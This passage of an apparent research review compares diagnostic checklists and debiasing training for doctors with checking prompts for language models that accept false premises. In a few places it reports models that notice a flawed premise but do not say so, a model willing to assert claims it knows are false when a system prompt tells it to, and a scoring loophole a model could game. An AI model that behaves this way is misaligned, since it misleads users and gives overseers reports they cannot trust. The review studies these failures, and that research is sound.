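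| Doctors and tracings | Plain instruction to check | Debiasing checklist | Content checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-years, no trap | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| First-years, wrong diagnosis in the note | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| First-years, several abnormalities | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Cardiology trainees, no trap | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Cardiology trainees, wrong diagnosis in the note | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
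| Cardiology trainees, several abnormalities | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

The misleading notes induced bias as intended, but neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the debiasing questions helped no more on the tracings designed to induce bias than on the others. With the content checklist, first-years made about a quarter fewer errors than controls when the note was misleading, but cardiology trainees did worse than their controls on the same tracings. The content checklist group had only 15 first-years and six trainees, so both differences are weak evidence.

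The doctors rarely changed their minds, revising 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), the same proportion as Monteiro's residents. The revised interpretations averaged 1.87 errors before the check and 1.86 after it. The control group also had to check its work, and everyone had received a lesson on diagnostic error, so the trial can't show whether a second look is better than none, though these figures make a large benefit seem unlikely.

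The result surprised people because the same content checklist had reduced errors in a 2013 experiment that AHRQ summarises, in which cardiology trainees made 0.39 errors per tracing with it and 1.04 without. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the earlier tracings were more complex and left more errors to find, which is plausible. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* reports another disappointing ECG trial, in which 31 paediatricians were randomly assigned to read children's tracings for signs linked to sudden cardiac death, with or without a checklist. Across 310 readings, the checklist brought no significant improvement.

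The Berlin and ECG results are compatible if a checklist's effect depends on the form of its content. Kämmer's helpful list included the correct diagnosis. Sibbald's content checklist had an instruction to look at the rhythm, which any doctor reading an ECG would probably have done anyway, and doctors still had to recognise what they saw.

### A process checklist after two weeks of practice

Most of these experiments tested people immediately after giving them a checklist. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, gave 48 final-year medical students in Malaysia two weeks to get used to one. The students attended a two-hour tutorial on thinking errors and learned the mnemonic TWED: is there a Threat to life or limb, what if I am Wrong, is the Evidence sufficient, and are Dispositional factors such as tiredness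 or a chaotic ward affecting me? The researchers told them to use it as often as possible during their emergency medicine rotation. Another 40 students had no tutorial.

The test at the end measured how students weighed new information. In one case, a man has chest pain and breathlessness after a blow to the chest, and the student is thinking of ordering an ECG. The student then learns that the lower right side of the man's chest is tender, and must say whether this makes the ECG more or less useful. Students scored up to 30 points for agreeing with a panel of ten emergency physicians.

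The median score was 18.65 with the TWED checklist and 18.15 without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.159). Chew and colleagues then analyzed the two halves of the test separately. The TWED group scored higher on the first five cases, 9.15 to 8.18 (p = 0.008), and slightly lower on the last five, 9.58 to 9.81. The researchers think the checklist helped until the students ran short of time and stopped using it. Some students complained that 30 minutes was too short and that they had to rush the later cases.

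The explanation is reasonable, but it came after an overall null result, and splitting a test in half makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. The researchers also randomised four teaching groups rather than individual students, so two unusually good groups could have produced the early lead. The trial is a weaker test of durability than the two-week gap suggests, because the researchers told the students to use TWED during the test. It therefore can't show whether the students would have used it without a reminder.

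An earlier experiment by Chew's group had much better results for TWED. Students who used it scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, and controls scored 12.5. These scores are from *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, a systematic review by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues of the literature up to February 2022.

### The count across studies

Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist reduced diagnostic error. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. The reviewers didn't pool the results because the studies were too different.

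They did ask which kinds of checklist had worked. Checklists that gave the doctor tasks to perform, such as measuring the intervals on an ECG or going through a chest X-ray region by region, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking reduced errors in four of ten, counting one mixed result as a success. Some studies fall into both groups. In one of the better results for a task checklist, medical students reading chest X-rays with several abnormalities found 50.1% of the abnormalities with the checklist and 41.9% without it.

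The reviewers classed lists of possible diagnoses as aids to thinking, together with the debiasing questions, so their "cognitive" group mixes the two types that Kämmer's experiment separated. Their result therefore doesn't show that content checklists work better than process checklists. Sibbald's group also ran four of the five successful task studies, and its 2019 comparison is one of the two failures.

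Study design may matter more than the type of checklist. Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after using a checklist reported a benefit (counting the one with mixed results), compared with two of the six randomised trials. As in the reflection trials, some of the before-and-after gains may come from the second look alone, although a second look doesn't always help. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, 14 people read X-rays with help from AI and then reviewed them with a checklist. Three became less accurate and none became more accurate.

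### From the laboratory to the clinic

AHRQ reviewed much the same literature and concluded in its brief that diagnostic checklists "are not ready for use in clinical practice". It considered content checklists more promising than process checklists, based on thin evidence. It also gave several reasons to expect the modest gains found in the laboratory to shrink on real wards.

Experiments require participants to use the checklist on every case, but busy doctors sometimes forget it. Experimenters also tend to choose hard cases and recruit students or residents, so there are more errors to correct than an experienced doctor would make on an ordinary day. AHRQ also warns that checklists take time and can lead doctors to order more tests, and that few studies have measured either effect.

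In a trial by Shimizu and colleagues, as AHRQ describes it, medical students diagnosed easy and difficult cases by intuition or with a checklist. A list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy on the difficult cases, while a debiasing checklist did not improve accuracy on either kind. On the easy cases, checklists made students less accurate. It would be hard to avoid this by saving checklists for difficult cases, because a doctor often can't tell in advance which cases those are. The finding is shaky, though, since Sibbald and colleagues describe the differences in the same trial as very small and inconsistent.

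Only one trial in AHRQ's summary table involved real patients. Ely and Graber (2015) randomly assigned 14 doctors at the University of Iowa to use a checklist or work as usual, and followed 100 of their patients. After examining a patient, doctors in the checklist group read aloud a card listing an average of 22 possible causes of the complaint. A month later, the researchers compared the original diagnosis with what had emerged since. The mean error rate was 11.2% with the checklist and 17.8% without (p = 0.46).

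A fall of that size would be worthwhile if it were real, but the trial was far too small to tell, with only 17 errors in total. A doctor's strengths and weaknesses also tend to affect the diagnoses of all their patients, so the trial effectively compared seven doctors with seven others. Ely and Graber calculated that they would have needed about 230 patients in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. Among the emergency doctors alone, the benefit was significant, with an error rate of 19.1% with the checklist and 45.0% without it, but that compares three doctors with two.

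Reading the card raised the number of diagnoses doctors had in mind from 4.3 to 6.5, but it led to only one corrected diagnosis in 53 patients. In that case, a doctor who had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure saw medication on the card and stopped two drugs, and the swelling went away. That correction accounts for about two points of the 6.6-percentage-point difference in error rates between the groups. The rest may be chance, or the doctors may have thought harder because they knew the card was coming. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading the card, which took only 80 seconds on average.

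Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested a computerised aid similar to the card on a much larger scale. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a program that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Study nurses reminded the doctors to use it. The researchers checked 1,204 patients over the next two weeks for signs of a poor diagnosis: a changed diagnosis, unscheduled care, an unexpected move to intensive care, or death. They found at least one sign in 18% of patients in each group. The true figure with the program could be anywhere from 14% to 23%, by a rough calculation from the published interval.

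This result is discouraging for content checklists, and the researchers weren't sceptics, since Hautz and two of his colleagues also worked on the Berlin experiment. In earlier evaluations the right diagnosis was among the program's suggestions about 89% of the time. If doctors in an emergency department responded like Kämmer's students, a list that good should have produced a large improvement. They probably had less to gain, because they had more experience than students and discussed every patient with a senior colleague. The outcome measure was also crude. Specialists who reviewed the records of 50 patients with a warning sign found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in only 54% of them, so a small improvement in diagnosis could have gone unnoticed.

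## Pooled effects and how long they last in people

Most trials of reflection and checklists have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis has a better chance of detecting one because it averages many trials' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because trials score diagnoses in different ways, researchers first convert each result to a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Cohen's d and Hedges' g are nearly identical versions of this measure.

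A dermatology trial shows what these effect sizes mean in percentage points. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 61 sixth-year medical students in Brazil diagnosed 12 images. One group then followed a set procedure to reflect on each image while the other did a time-filling task, and both groups gave a final diagnosis. The students who reflected got 49.7% right and the controls 38.4%. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the 11-point gap is an effect size of roughly 0.84. On the same scale, an effect size of 0.2 is a little under three points and 0.4 is a little over five. The conversion is rough because it uses the spread of scores from a single trial of students.

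### Two averages for clinicians

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies published between 2000 and 2016 on ways to improve diagnosis. The studies included 4,380 medical professionals and tested workshops, checklists, feedback, reflection and instructions to think analytically. The reviewers could calculate an average effect only for guided reflection. The effect size was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), or about five percentage points on the dermatology scale.

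Immediate feedback and showing students how to reflect on contrasting examples also looked promising, but the reviewers couldn't pool those results because of problems in the studies' methods. The 0.38 therefore doesn't apply to checklists or to cognitive forcing strategies in general, and only some of the 4,380 people contributed to it. Prakash and colleagues say the effectiveness of the other strategies is unknown.

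Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, reviewed only tools that people could use at work and found 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and professionals. The results varied a lot. I² was 70%, meaning that about 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Much of this variation came from three studies that trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. Without those three, I² fell to 38% and the average effect was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29), or about three percentage points.

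Staal and colleagues also looked for factors that made the tools work better, but found no significant differences between subgroups. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, a review favourable to the method, repeats the common view that reflection helps mainly with difficult cases. The subgroup results count somewhat against that view but don't refute it, because a few dozen small studies can easily miss such a difference.

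Several differences probably explain why one average is nearly twice the other. Prakash's figure covers only guided reflection, which Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, had already found to be the most consistently successful of the methods they reviewed. Staal's figure averages over different kinds of tool and leaves out studies with prior training.

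Prakash's search ended in 2016, two years before Lambe's trial found that guided reflection didn't help students, so that result couldn't lower Prakash's average. Staal's search ran until October 2021. The intervals around the two averages also overlap slightly, so some of the gap may be chance.

Staal's figure is the better guide to what a checking prompt might do, because it comes from tools that people used without training. She and her colleagues call the gain of three extra correct diagnoses in every hundred small but clinically important, and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. But the evidence is mostly experimental, and the large Swiss trial of a diagnostic program in emergency departments found no benefit.

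In her doctoral thesis, *Unraveling Clinical Reasoning and Diagnostic Error*, Staal (2023) found that clinicians' errors depended on whether they had the relevant knowledge and how easily they could access it, and were not related to differences in how they reasoned. She attributes the benefit of these tools to improving that knowledge or supplying it from outside, for example through the electronic health record. If she is right, an instruction only to think again should help less than the average tool. The meta-analysis can't confirm this, because it found no factor that separated the better tools from the worse.

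### Why so many trials find nothing

Many individual trials found no effect even though the average effect is positive, largely because the trials were small. The studies in Staal's review had 94 participants on average. If a tool has an effect of 0.20, a trial that splits 94 people into two equal groups has about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. A trial of this design would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance. Trials that compare people with their own earlier answers need fewer.

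This challenges the claim by Pelaccia and colleagues that debiasing strategies "have proven ineffective" at reducing diagnostic errors. They rely on individual trials that found no difference, but most of those trials couldn't have detected a gain of three points. Still, a gain of that size is far from full protection against error. Researchers still disagree about these strategies. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) describes forcing strategies as promising against anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first impression.

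An average can also hide large differences between tools. If one tool has an effect of 0.60 and two others have none, the average is 0.20, but a null result would be correct for two of the three tools. Something like this happened in Kämmer's Berlin experiment, where a list that included the right diagnosis helped far more than the prompt to list alternatives.

Publication bias pushes the average up. A trial with 47 people in each group needs an observed effect size of about 0.4 to reach significance, which is twice Staal's average, so if journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will tend to exaggerate the benefit. *Do games work?* (2026), a meta-analysis of games that teach clinical reasoning, reports signs of this bias and warns that its own pooled effects may be too high. But journals have published plenty of null trials of reflection and checklists, so the bias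 is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

The scoring method can also show a benefit where there is none. In Lambe's trial, giving credit for any listed alternative would have shown a 23-point gain from the shorter version of reflection, while scoring the final answer would have shown a five-point loss. A language model could likewise earn credit by mentioning that a premise might be false and then answering as if it were true.

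It also matters whether a trial includes healthy patients. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which clinicians had between one and 20 seconds to read a heart tracing or chest X-ray. With more time, they found slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed between five and 20 seconds. They seem to have shifted their threshold for calling an image abnormal. If the experimenters had used only abnormal images, this shift would have looked like better diagnosis. Pooling trials without healthy patients can't solve this problem, because none of those trials can measure false alarms.

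### What people retain after training

Most of these studies tested people immediately. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies that retested people at least two weeks after training against cognitive biases, to find out whether improvements last. They also looked for transfer, meaning better decisions in a realistic situation unlike the training. Of 52 articles, 12 met their standard for retention and one met their standard for transfer.

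Eleven of the 12 used games or videos. These covered only six biases, which the reviewers link to the work of military intelligence analysts. The six include confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs, and the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than one's peers. The table gives the main results and those of a later study of a university course.

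| Training | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Games with practice and feedback | 8 to 12 weeks | Most of the reductions in bias, usually larger than after a video |
| Training videos | 8 to 12 weeks | Reductions in some biases, but in three studies no effect on confirmation bias |
| Slideshow lecture or game alone | 4 weeks | Significantly less than at first |
| Slideshow lecture plus game | 4 weeks | The full effect |
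| Practice in spotting similar problems | 4 weeks | Gains on a combined score for four statistical biases, but on no single bias |
| Semester-long critical thinking class | 16 months | Large reductions in four of five biases |

Knowing about a bias did little to prevent it. Korteling and colleagues report that in one comparison of games with a video, the video taught people the definitions of the biases better, but the best games reduced the biases more. Repetition helped in three of the four studies that tested it. For one bias, playing a game twice worked no better than playing it once when people were tested straight after training, and the benefit of the second play appeared only 12 weeks later. Immediate tests can therefore underestimate the effect of training as well as overestimate it.

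Some of the apparent retention comes from taking the tests. In one experiment, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. Practice with the questions seems to have helped them, though less than the games helped other participants.

Sellier and colleagues ran the one study of transfer, with 290 graduate students. The students played a game that warned them about biases, explained how each one distorts judgement, and gave them coaching and feedback. Up to 52 days later, they worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. According to Korteling and colleagues, trained students were 19% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Sellier and colleagues report 29% in their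 own abstract.

Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer, and call it too low to be substantial. The figure compares how often two groups made the wrong choice, and a reduction of that size is respectable for a single training session. Their stronger objection is that they suspect the students had learned a "trick", looking for contrary evidence when someone hands them a hypothesis, without becoming less prone to confirmation bias in general. One business case can't rule this out. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions, and call for studies lasting at least a year.

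Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected much more evidence but did not limit it to delayed tests. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students, and 41 of these supplied data for an average effect of 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39), which means an average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. They judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. They concluded that the training works on the tasks it targets, but left open whether it changes decisions outside the classroom. Their average therefore can't show whether the effect survives a long delay or carries over to new tasks.

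The two reviews differ on confirmation bias. Several of the game studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed found a lasting reduction. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the newer review, two of its researchers write that educational games did better than lectures, but that education could hardly reduce confirmation bias. The games in the older review may have succeeded because they combined practice with immediate feedback, which the two researchers also call the key to successful training. Or, as Korteling's "trick" objection implies, the games may have improved performance only on a narrow kind of test.

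The longest-lasting effect comes from a field experiment with 397 undergraduates, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026). A critical thinking class taught five rules, such as ignoring money that one can't get back. The class introduced each rule with an easy example, like someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already invested. Once the students had agreed to the rule, they spent the rest of the semester applying it to harder problems, mixed with problems that called for other rules. Sixteen months after the class ended, they still did much better than students from other philosophy classes on new questions about four of the five rules (Cohen's d above 0.80). The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

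In an earlier study of the class, Bishop and colleagues couldn't rule out that the students had just become more sceptical of everything (a threshold shift). They added a check for this in the main experiment and still conclude that the class reduced the four biases. However, the students were enrolled in ordinary university courses, so the groups may have differed in motivation, and those who answered the survey 16 months later may have been the keenest. Even so, the result shows that a semester of practice can achieve something a 90-minute seminar probably can't.

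### Steps people remember and steps the setting imposes

All of this training teaches people a step they must remember to use. They have to notice that a situation calls for it, recall it and find time to apply it. If they fail at any of these, the training has no effect, however well they learned it. The McMaster seminar on forcing strategies, the games and the critical thinking class all depended on memory in this way.

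The setting can also require a step each time, as the program did with the SLOW checklist. In most trials of guided reflection, the experimenters likewise told doctors to reflect and gave them a procedure. Bishop and colleagues similarly distinguish between training people to reason differently and changing the environment in which they decide.

*Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) tested whether students could go from reflecting when required to remembering to do it themselves. On the first three new cases, students who had learned the procedure recalled more features related to their diagnosis than students who hadn't, which suggests that they were reflecting more but not necessarily that they made better diagnoses. There was no difference on the last three cases, which the researchers had described as difficult. One possible reason is that this description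 prompted the untrained students to reflect as well.

A checking prompt is like the imposed steps because the software gives the model the same text with every question, so nothing has to be retained for eight weeks. The pooled effects for clinicians, especially Staal's 0.20, are therefore a closer comparison than the retention studies. The prompt's effect could still weaken over a long conversation or fail on a new kind of premise.

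Imposing the instruction also doesn't guarantee a useful check. Even when a separate first step makes the model assess the premises, its answer may be empty, just as participants in the SLOW trial may have clicked through the checklist without thinking.

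## Why models accept premises they could question

Software can force a model to assess a premise before it answers, but this only helps if the model can judge the premise better than it otherwise would. That depends on why it accepts false premises. It may lack the fact that contradicts the premise, or it may have the fact and fail to apply it. It may also treat the premise as an assumption the user is entitled to make, like the assumption in a maths problem that apples cost a dollar each.

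Missing knowledge corresponds to the knowledge account of doctors' errors, and unused knowledge corresponds to the bias account. Accepting a premise because the prompt stipulates it has no close counterpart in the clinical trials, since nobody expects a doctor to accept a diagnosis just because it appears in a referral letter.

### Missing knowledge

A model is most likely to lack the relevant fact when a falsehood is newer than its training data. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, tested this on 15 models with EchoMist, a benchmark of queries that contain misinformation as an unstated assumption. In one query, the writer asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation, assuming that the towers emit harmful radiation. The researchers took the false claims from real conversations with chatbots and social media.

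Most models accepted misinformation that first appeared in 2025, mostly after their training data ended, in more than 70% of their replies. They accepted misinformation from before 2024 much less often. A model can't be expected to recognise a new rumour, but it can reply that it is unable to confirm it, and few replies did so.

A model's knowledge of a claim can also be partial. Guo and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether claims were true and measured how uncertain they were. The more uncertain a model was about a claim, the worse it handled queries that assumed the claim (correlations of −0.47 to −0.55). These models questioned doubtful premises less readily than familiar ones, whereas a cautious person would question them more readily.

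### Knowledge the model has but doesn't use

Missing knowledge can't explain most of the EchoMist failures, because the models all did far better when the query openly asked whether the claim was true. In the main test, Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the misinformation in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37.3%, and OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, in 25.8%.

Guo and colleagues also turned the claims into multiple-choice questions, adding a true claim for each false one, and Llama-3.1-70B got 81.8% right. If the model reinforced every claim it got wrong in that test, about 18% of them, that would still leave 39 of the 57 percentage points unexplained. This estimate is rough, because the 81.8% includes true claims and some false claims appear in more queries than others, but the gap is too large for ignorance alone to explain.

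The phrasing of a false claim affects how often models accept it. Guo and colleagues rewrote each claim in several ways, and models did worst when the query presupposed the claim without stating it, passing on the misinformation in about 60% of replies.

The Minerva-7B study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, made a similar comparison, presenting each of its 25 falsehoods in five ways.

| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Facts on which the falsehood persisted, out of 25 |
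|---|---|
| Presupposed by a question about something else | 18 |
| Backed by an appeal to consensus | 4 |
| Backed by an invented source | 3 |
| Stated openly as a premise | 3 |
| Put as a leading question | 1 |

The model also answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly. However, the comparison changes both how the falsehood is presented and what the question is about. The paper describes the question as identical in all five versions, but its example of a presupposed falsehood asks for the population of London, "capital of France", while the other versions ask for the truth itself. A question about population gives the model little reason to mention which country London is in. The 18 failures therefore show that Minerva often leaves a falsehood uncorrected when the question is about something else, but not necessarily that presupposing a falsehood makes it more convincing.

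The researchers then translated Minerva's internal activity into words to look for the missing fact. The correct word was among the ten highest-ranked in 25 of the model's 29 wrong answers, including all 18 where the question presupposed the falsehood. When they erased the part of the activity that corresponded to the false word, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of those 25 cases. Erasing a random part corrected none. This is good evidence that Minerva had the fact available in at least some of these cases, though it comes from one small model and only 25 facts.

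Models don't always use the information they contain. The same researchers trained a simple classifier to read truth from Minerva's internal activity with 77% accuracy, but erasing the information the classifier relied on didn't correct any answers. This is a reason to be cautious about similar findings, such as Wagner's result that models' internal states separate false premises from sound ones better than their answers do.

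Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar gap in questions that break a rule of mathematics or programming. Asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, a model may answer 0. In 11 models, a single pattern of internal activity separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This pattern was almost unrelated to the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening the pattern for impossible questions changed how often models treated a question as invalid, so the information can affect the answer even though it often doesn't. Du and Hu warn against treating impossible questions and false factual premises as one problem, so their result makes the same explanation more plausible for false premises but doesn't establish it.

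Some models seem to notice a flaw and then not report it. Li and colleagues observed this in the working of some reasoning models, and their figures for o4-mini fit this pattern. Without a prompt to check, o4-mini reported only 4.0% of flaws. On the easier problems, its replies averaged 782 tokens (words or parts of words) when the problem had a flaw and 331 when it didn't. The extra length may just come from trying to solve an inconsistent problem, but it would be odd if the model hadn't detected the flaw at all.

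Anthropic tests whether its Claude models use what they know when a question contains a false premise. Its testers ask about each made-up concept twice, once to check whether the model thinks it exists and once as if it did ("How is X typically applied?"). Two Claude Opus models scored above 96% in February 2026, leaving almost no room for improvement on that set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same kind of test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first and Mythos 5 second, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview.

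These scores give the share of premises that a model rejects both times. A model loses a point if it accepts the premise only when the user presupposes it, or if it treats the made-up concept as real from the start. The scores therefore can't show how much of the remaining failure is due to unused knowledge.

### Premises that take several steps to refute

Sometimes a model can refute a premise only by combining facts. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions with such premises, covering seven countries. One question is which Iranian won the men's 125 kg freestyle wrestling at the Olympics where Zahra Nemati first carried her country's flag. To reject the premise, the model has to work out that this was Rio in 2016 and recall that no Iranian won that event there. Iran's only freestyle gold in Rio went to Hassan Yazdani, at 74 kg. He is one of the three wrestlers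 offered as answers, so a model that recalls only some of the facts can easily pick him.

The fourth option, "I do not know", was always the correct answer. Models that chose it then had to indicate whether they were unsure or had detected false information.

| Model (February 2025) | Chose "I do not know" | Gave false information as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
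| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the first column, so only Claude did much better than chance. The percentages in the second column are probably out of the "I do not know" answers, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek score higher there than in the first. If so, Claude recognised a false premise in only about 11% of the questions (0.46 × 0.23).

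None of the four options let the models say that the question was wrong, which may have lowered their scores. But they did no better when Shafiei and colleagues asked for an answer with a brief explanation. Claude again scored 46%, while GPT-4o scored 20% and Gemini 18%. The set also has no sound questions for comparison.

These failures could happen because the model doesn't know a fact, such as who won the 125 kg event, or because it knows every fact it needs but never puts them together. Shafiei and colleagues didn't test the steps separately, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

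### Premises the user may stipulate

Accepting a premise is often right. Someone who asks what follows from a diagnosis usually wants the answer to start from that diagnosis. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains that models keep asking whether there was a diagnosis when the user has moved on to what it implies. This is Larson's opinion, not a measurement, but it describes a real drawback of too much checking.

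Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested when models accept a premise supplied by the user. The experiment added an invented premise to school arithmetic problems that did nothing to support it. The premise was either usable, meaning it supplied a number the model could calculate with, or inert, such as a person's place of birth. It was about either someone in the problem or someone who wasn't. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and four models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters answered all of them.

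One problem gives enough information to work out that there are 14 items, but no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The problem supported neither premise, but the price made a calculation possible.

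The table gives the share of replies that flagged the question as unanswerable from the information given, and the share that answered it anyway.

| Model | Person in the problem? | Flagged: inert premise | Flagged: usable premise | Answered: inert premise | Answered: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 87% | 64% | 29% | 51% |
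| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69% | 55% | 28% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 91% | 79% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92% | 84% | 23% | 39% |

When the premise was usable, models flagged the question 8 to 30 percentage points less often and answered it 9 to 37 points more often. All 16 differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Flagging fell less in the larger model of each family, but it still fell. When the usable premise was about a person in the problem, Gemma-4-26B both flagged the question and answered it at least 27% of the time, since the two rates add up to more than 100%.

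Madiraju points out that $42 is a reasonable answer. Nobody told the models to reject premises introduced in the question, and people normally go along with a premise that a speaker supplies. The premises were also only unsupported, not shown to be false. The experiment therefore shows that models are more likely to object when they have nothing to calculate with, not that they fail a check they were asked to make.

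A model that never checked any premise would still object to the Ohio question, because Jones's birthplace doesn't help find a total in dollars. So an objection to an inert premise is weak evidence that the model checked it. This doesn't explain why the models also flagged about half or more of the questions with usable premises, which suggests that they don't treat every "given that" as a stipulation.

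Two of Madiraju's other results are harder to explain as cooperation. In questions about a text passage, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented premise. And when Madiraju changed one number late in a worked solution to a wrong one, Gemma-4-E2B reached the right answer in only 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing. The model could have checked the number against the problem, so this looks more like a failure to use what it knew than respect for the user's wishes, although Madiraju ran this test on only one small model.

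*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. Stronger wording doesn't change what the model knows, so deference to the user is a likely explanation. Minerva rejected most openly stated falsehoods, but in those prompts the falsehood was followed by a request for the truth, which comes close to inviting disagreement.

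Models can show similar deference to developers who write system prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when a system prompt instructs it to and the harm seems low.

### What each cause predicts for a checking prompt

A checking prompt tells the model to look for a false premise and also gives it permission to object. How much each of these matters should depend on why the model accepted the premise.

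| Why the model accepts the premise | Expected contest rate | Expected false-challenge rate |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the fact | Little change, or a rise from general suspicion | Rises along with the contest rate |
| It has the fact but doesn't apply it | Rises | Stays roughly the same |
| It knows the facts but hasn't combined them | Rises if the model works through each step | Stays roughly the same if it gets the steps right |
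| It treats the premise as stipulated | Rises | Stays low on factual questions, rises on hypothetical ones |

If a rumour began after training ended, the prompt gives the model nothing to check it against, so the best possible reply is that the model can't confirm the premise. For the 5G question, Llama-3.1-70B probably has the knowledge it needs, and a reminder could be enough. The effect on the wrestling question is harder to predict, because the model may give a quick yes or no on whether the question contains a false assumption before working out which Olympics it refers to.

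Stipulation, where the model accepts a premise because it thinks the user wants it assumed, is the easiest cause to remove, because a prompt can change what the model thinks the user wants. The prompt could therefore produce a large gain without making the model any better at recognising false premises. It would also make the model less useful to people who did mean their premise as a supposition, like a shopkeeper who wants to know what 14 items would bring in at $3 each. Most tests of checking prompts would miss this problem if their sound questions contained only true premises and no hypothetical ones.

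Real question sets mix these causes, so a prompt can work well on one and badly on another. For questions about familiar myths, unused knowledge and deference probably explain most failures, and a prompt has a fair chance of helping. For questions about recent events and specialist subjects, missing knowledge probably matters more. A weak model may not benefit even when it has the facts. A labelling prompt that Madiraju tried on Gemma-4-E2B made the model's answers worse.

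## What a checking prompt changes in a model

Some of the best results for making a model check before it answers come from problems that contain no false premise. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) tested verification-first prompting, in which they gave a model a problem and a candidate answer, warned it that the answer might be wrong, and told it to check that answer before working out its own. The candidate didn't have to be plausible. It was always 1 for maths problems and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

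Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting wrong answer is 10 cents. If a model first has to check whether the ball costs $1, it works out that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3, which is more than $1.10. It has then written down both conditions, so it is less likely to overlook one when it solves the problem.

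Wu and Yao tested eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Verification-first prompting beat an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and it lengthened the output by only 20–50%. It also helped some of the strongest models of 2025. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 94.9% with it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. That was about 30% fewer errors than without it, but a difference of only about four answers. The prompt also led models, especially smaller ones, to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right, much as reflection led some of Lambe's students to abandon a correct diagnosis.

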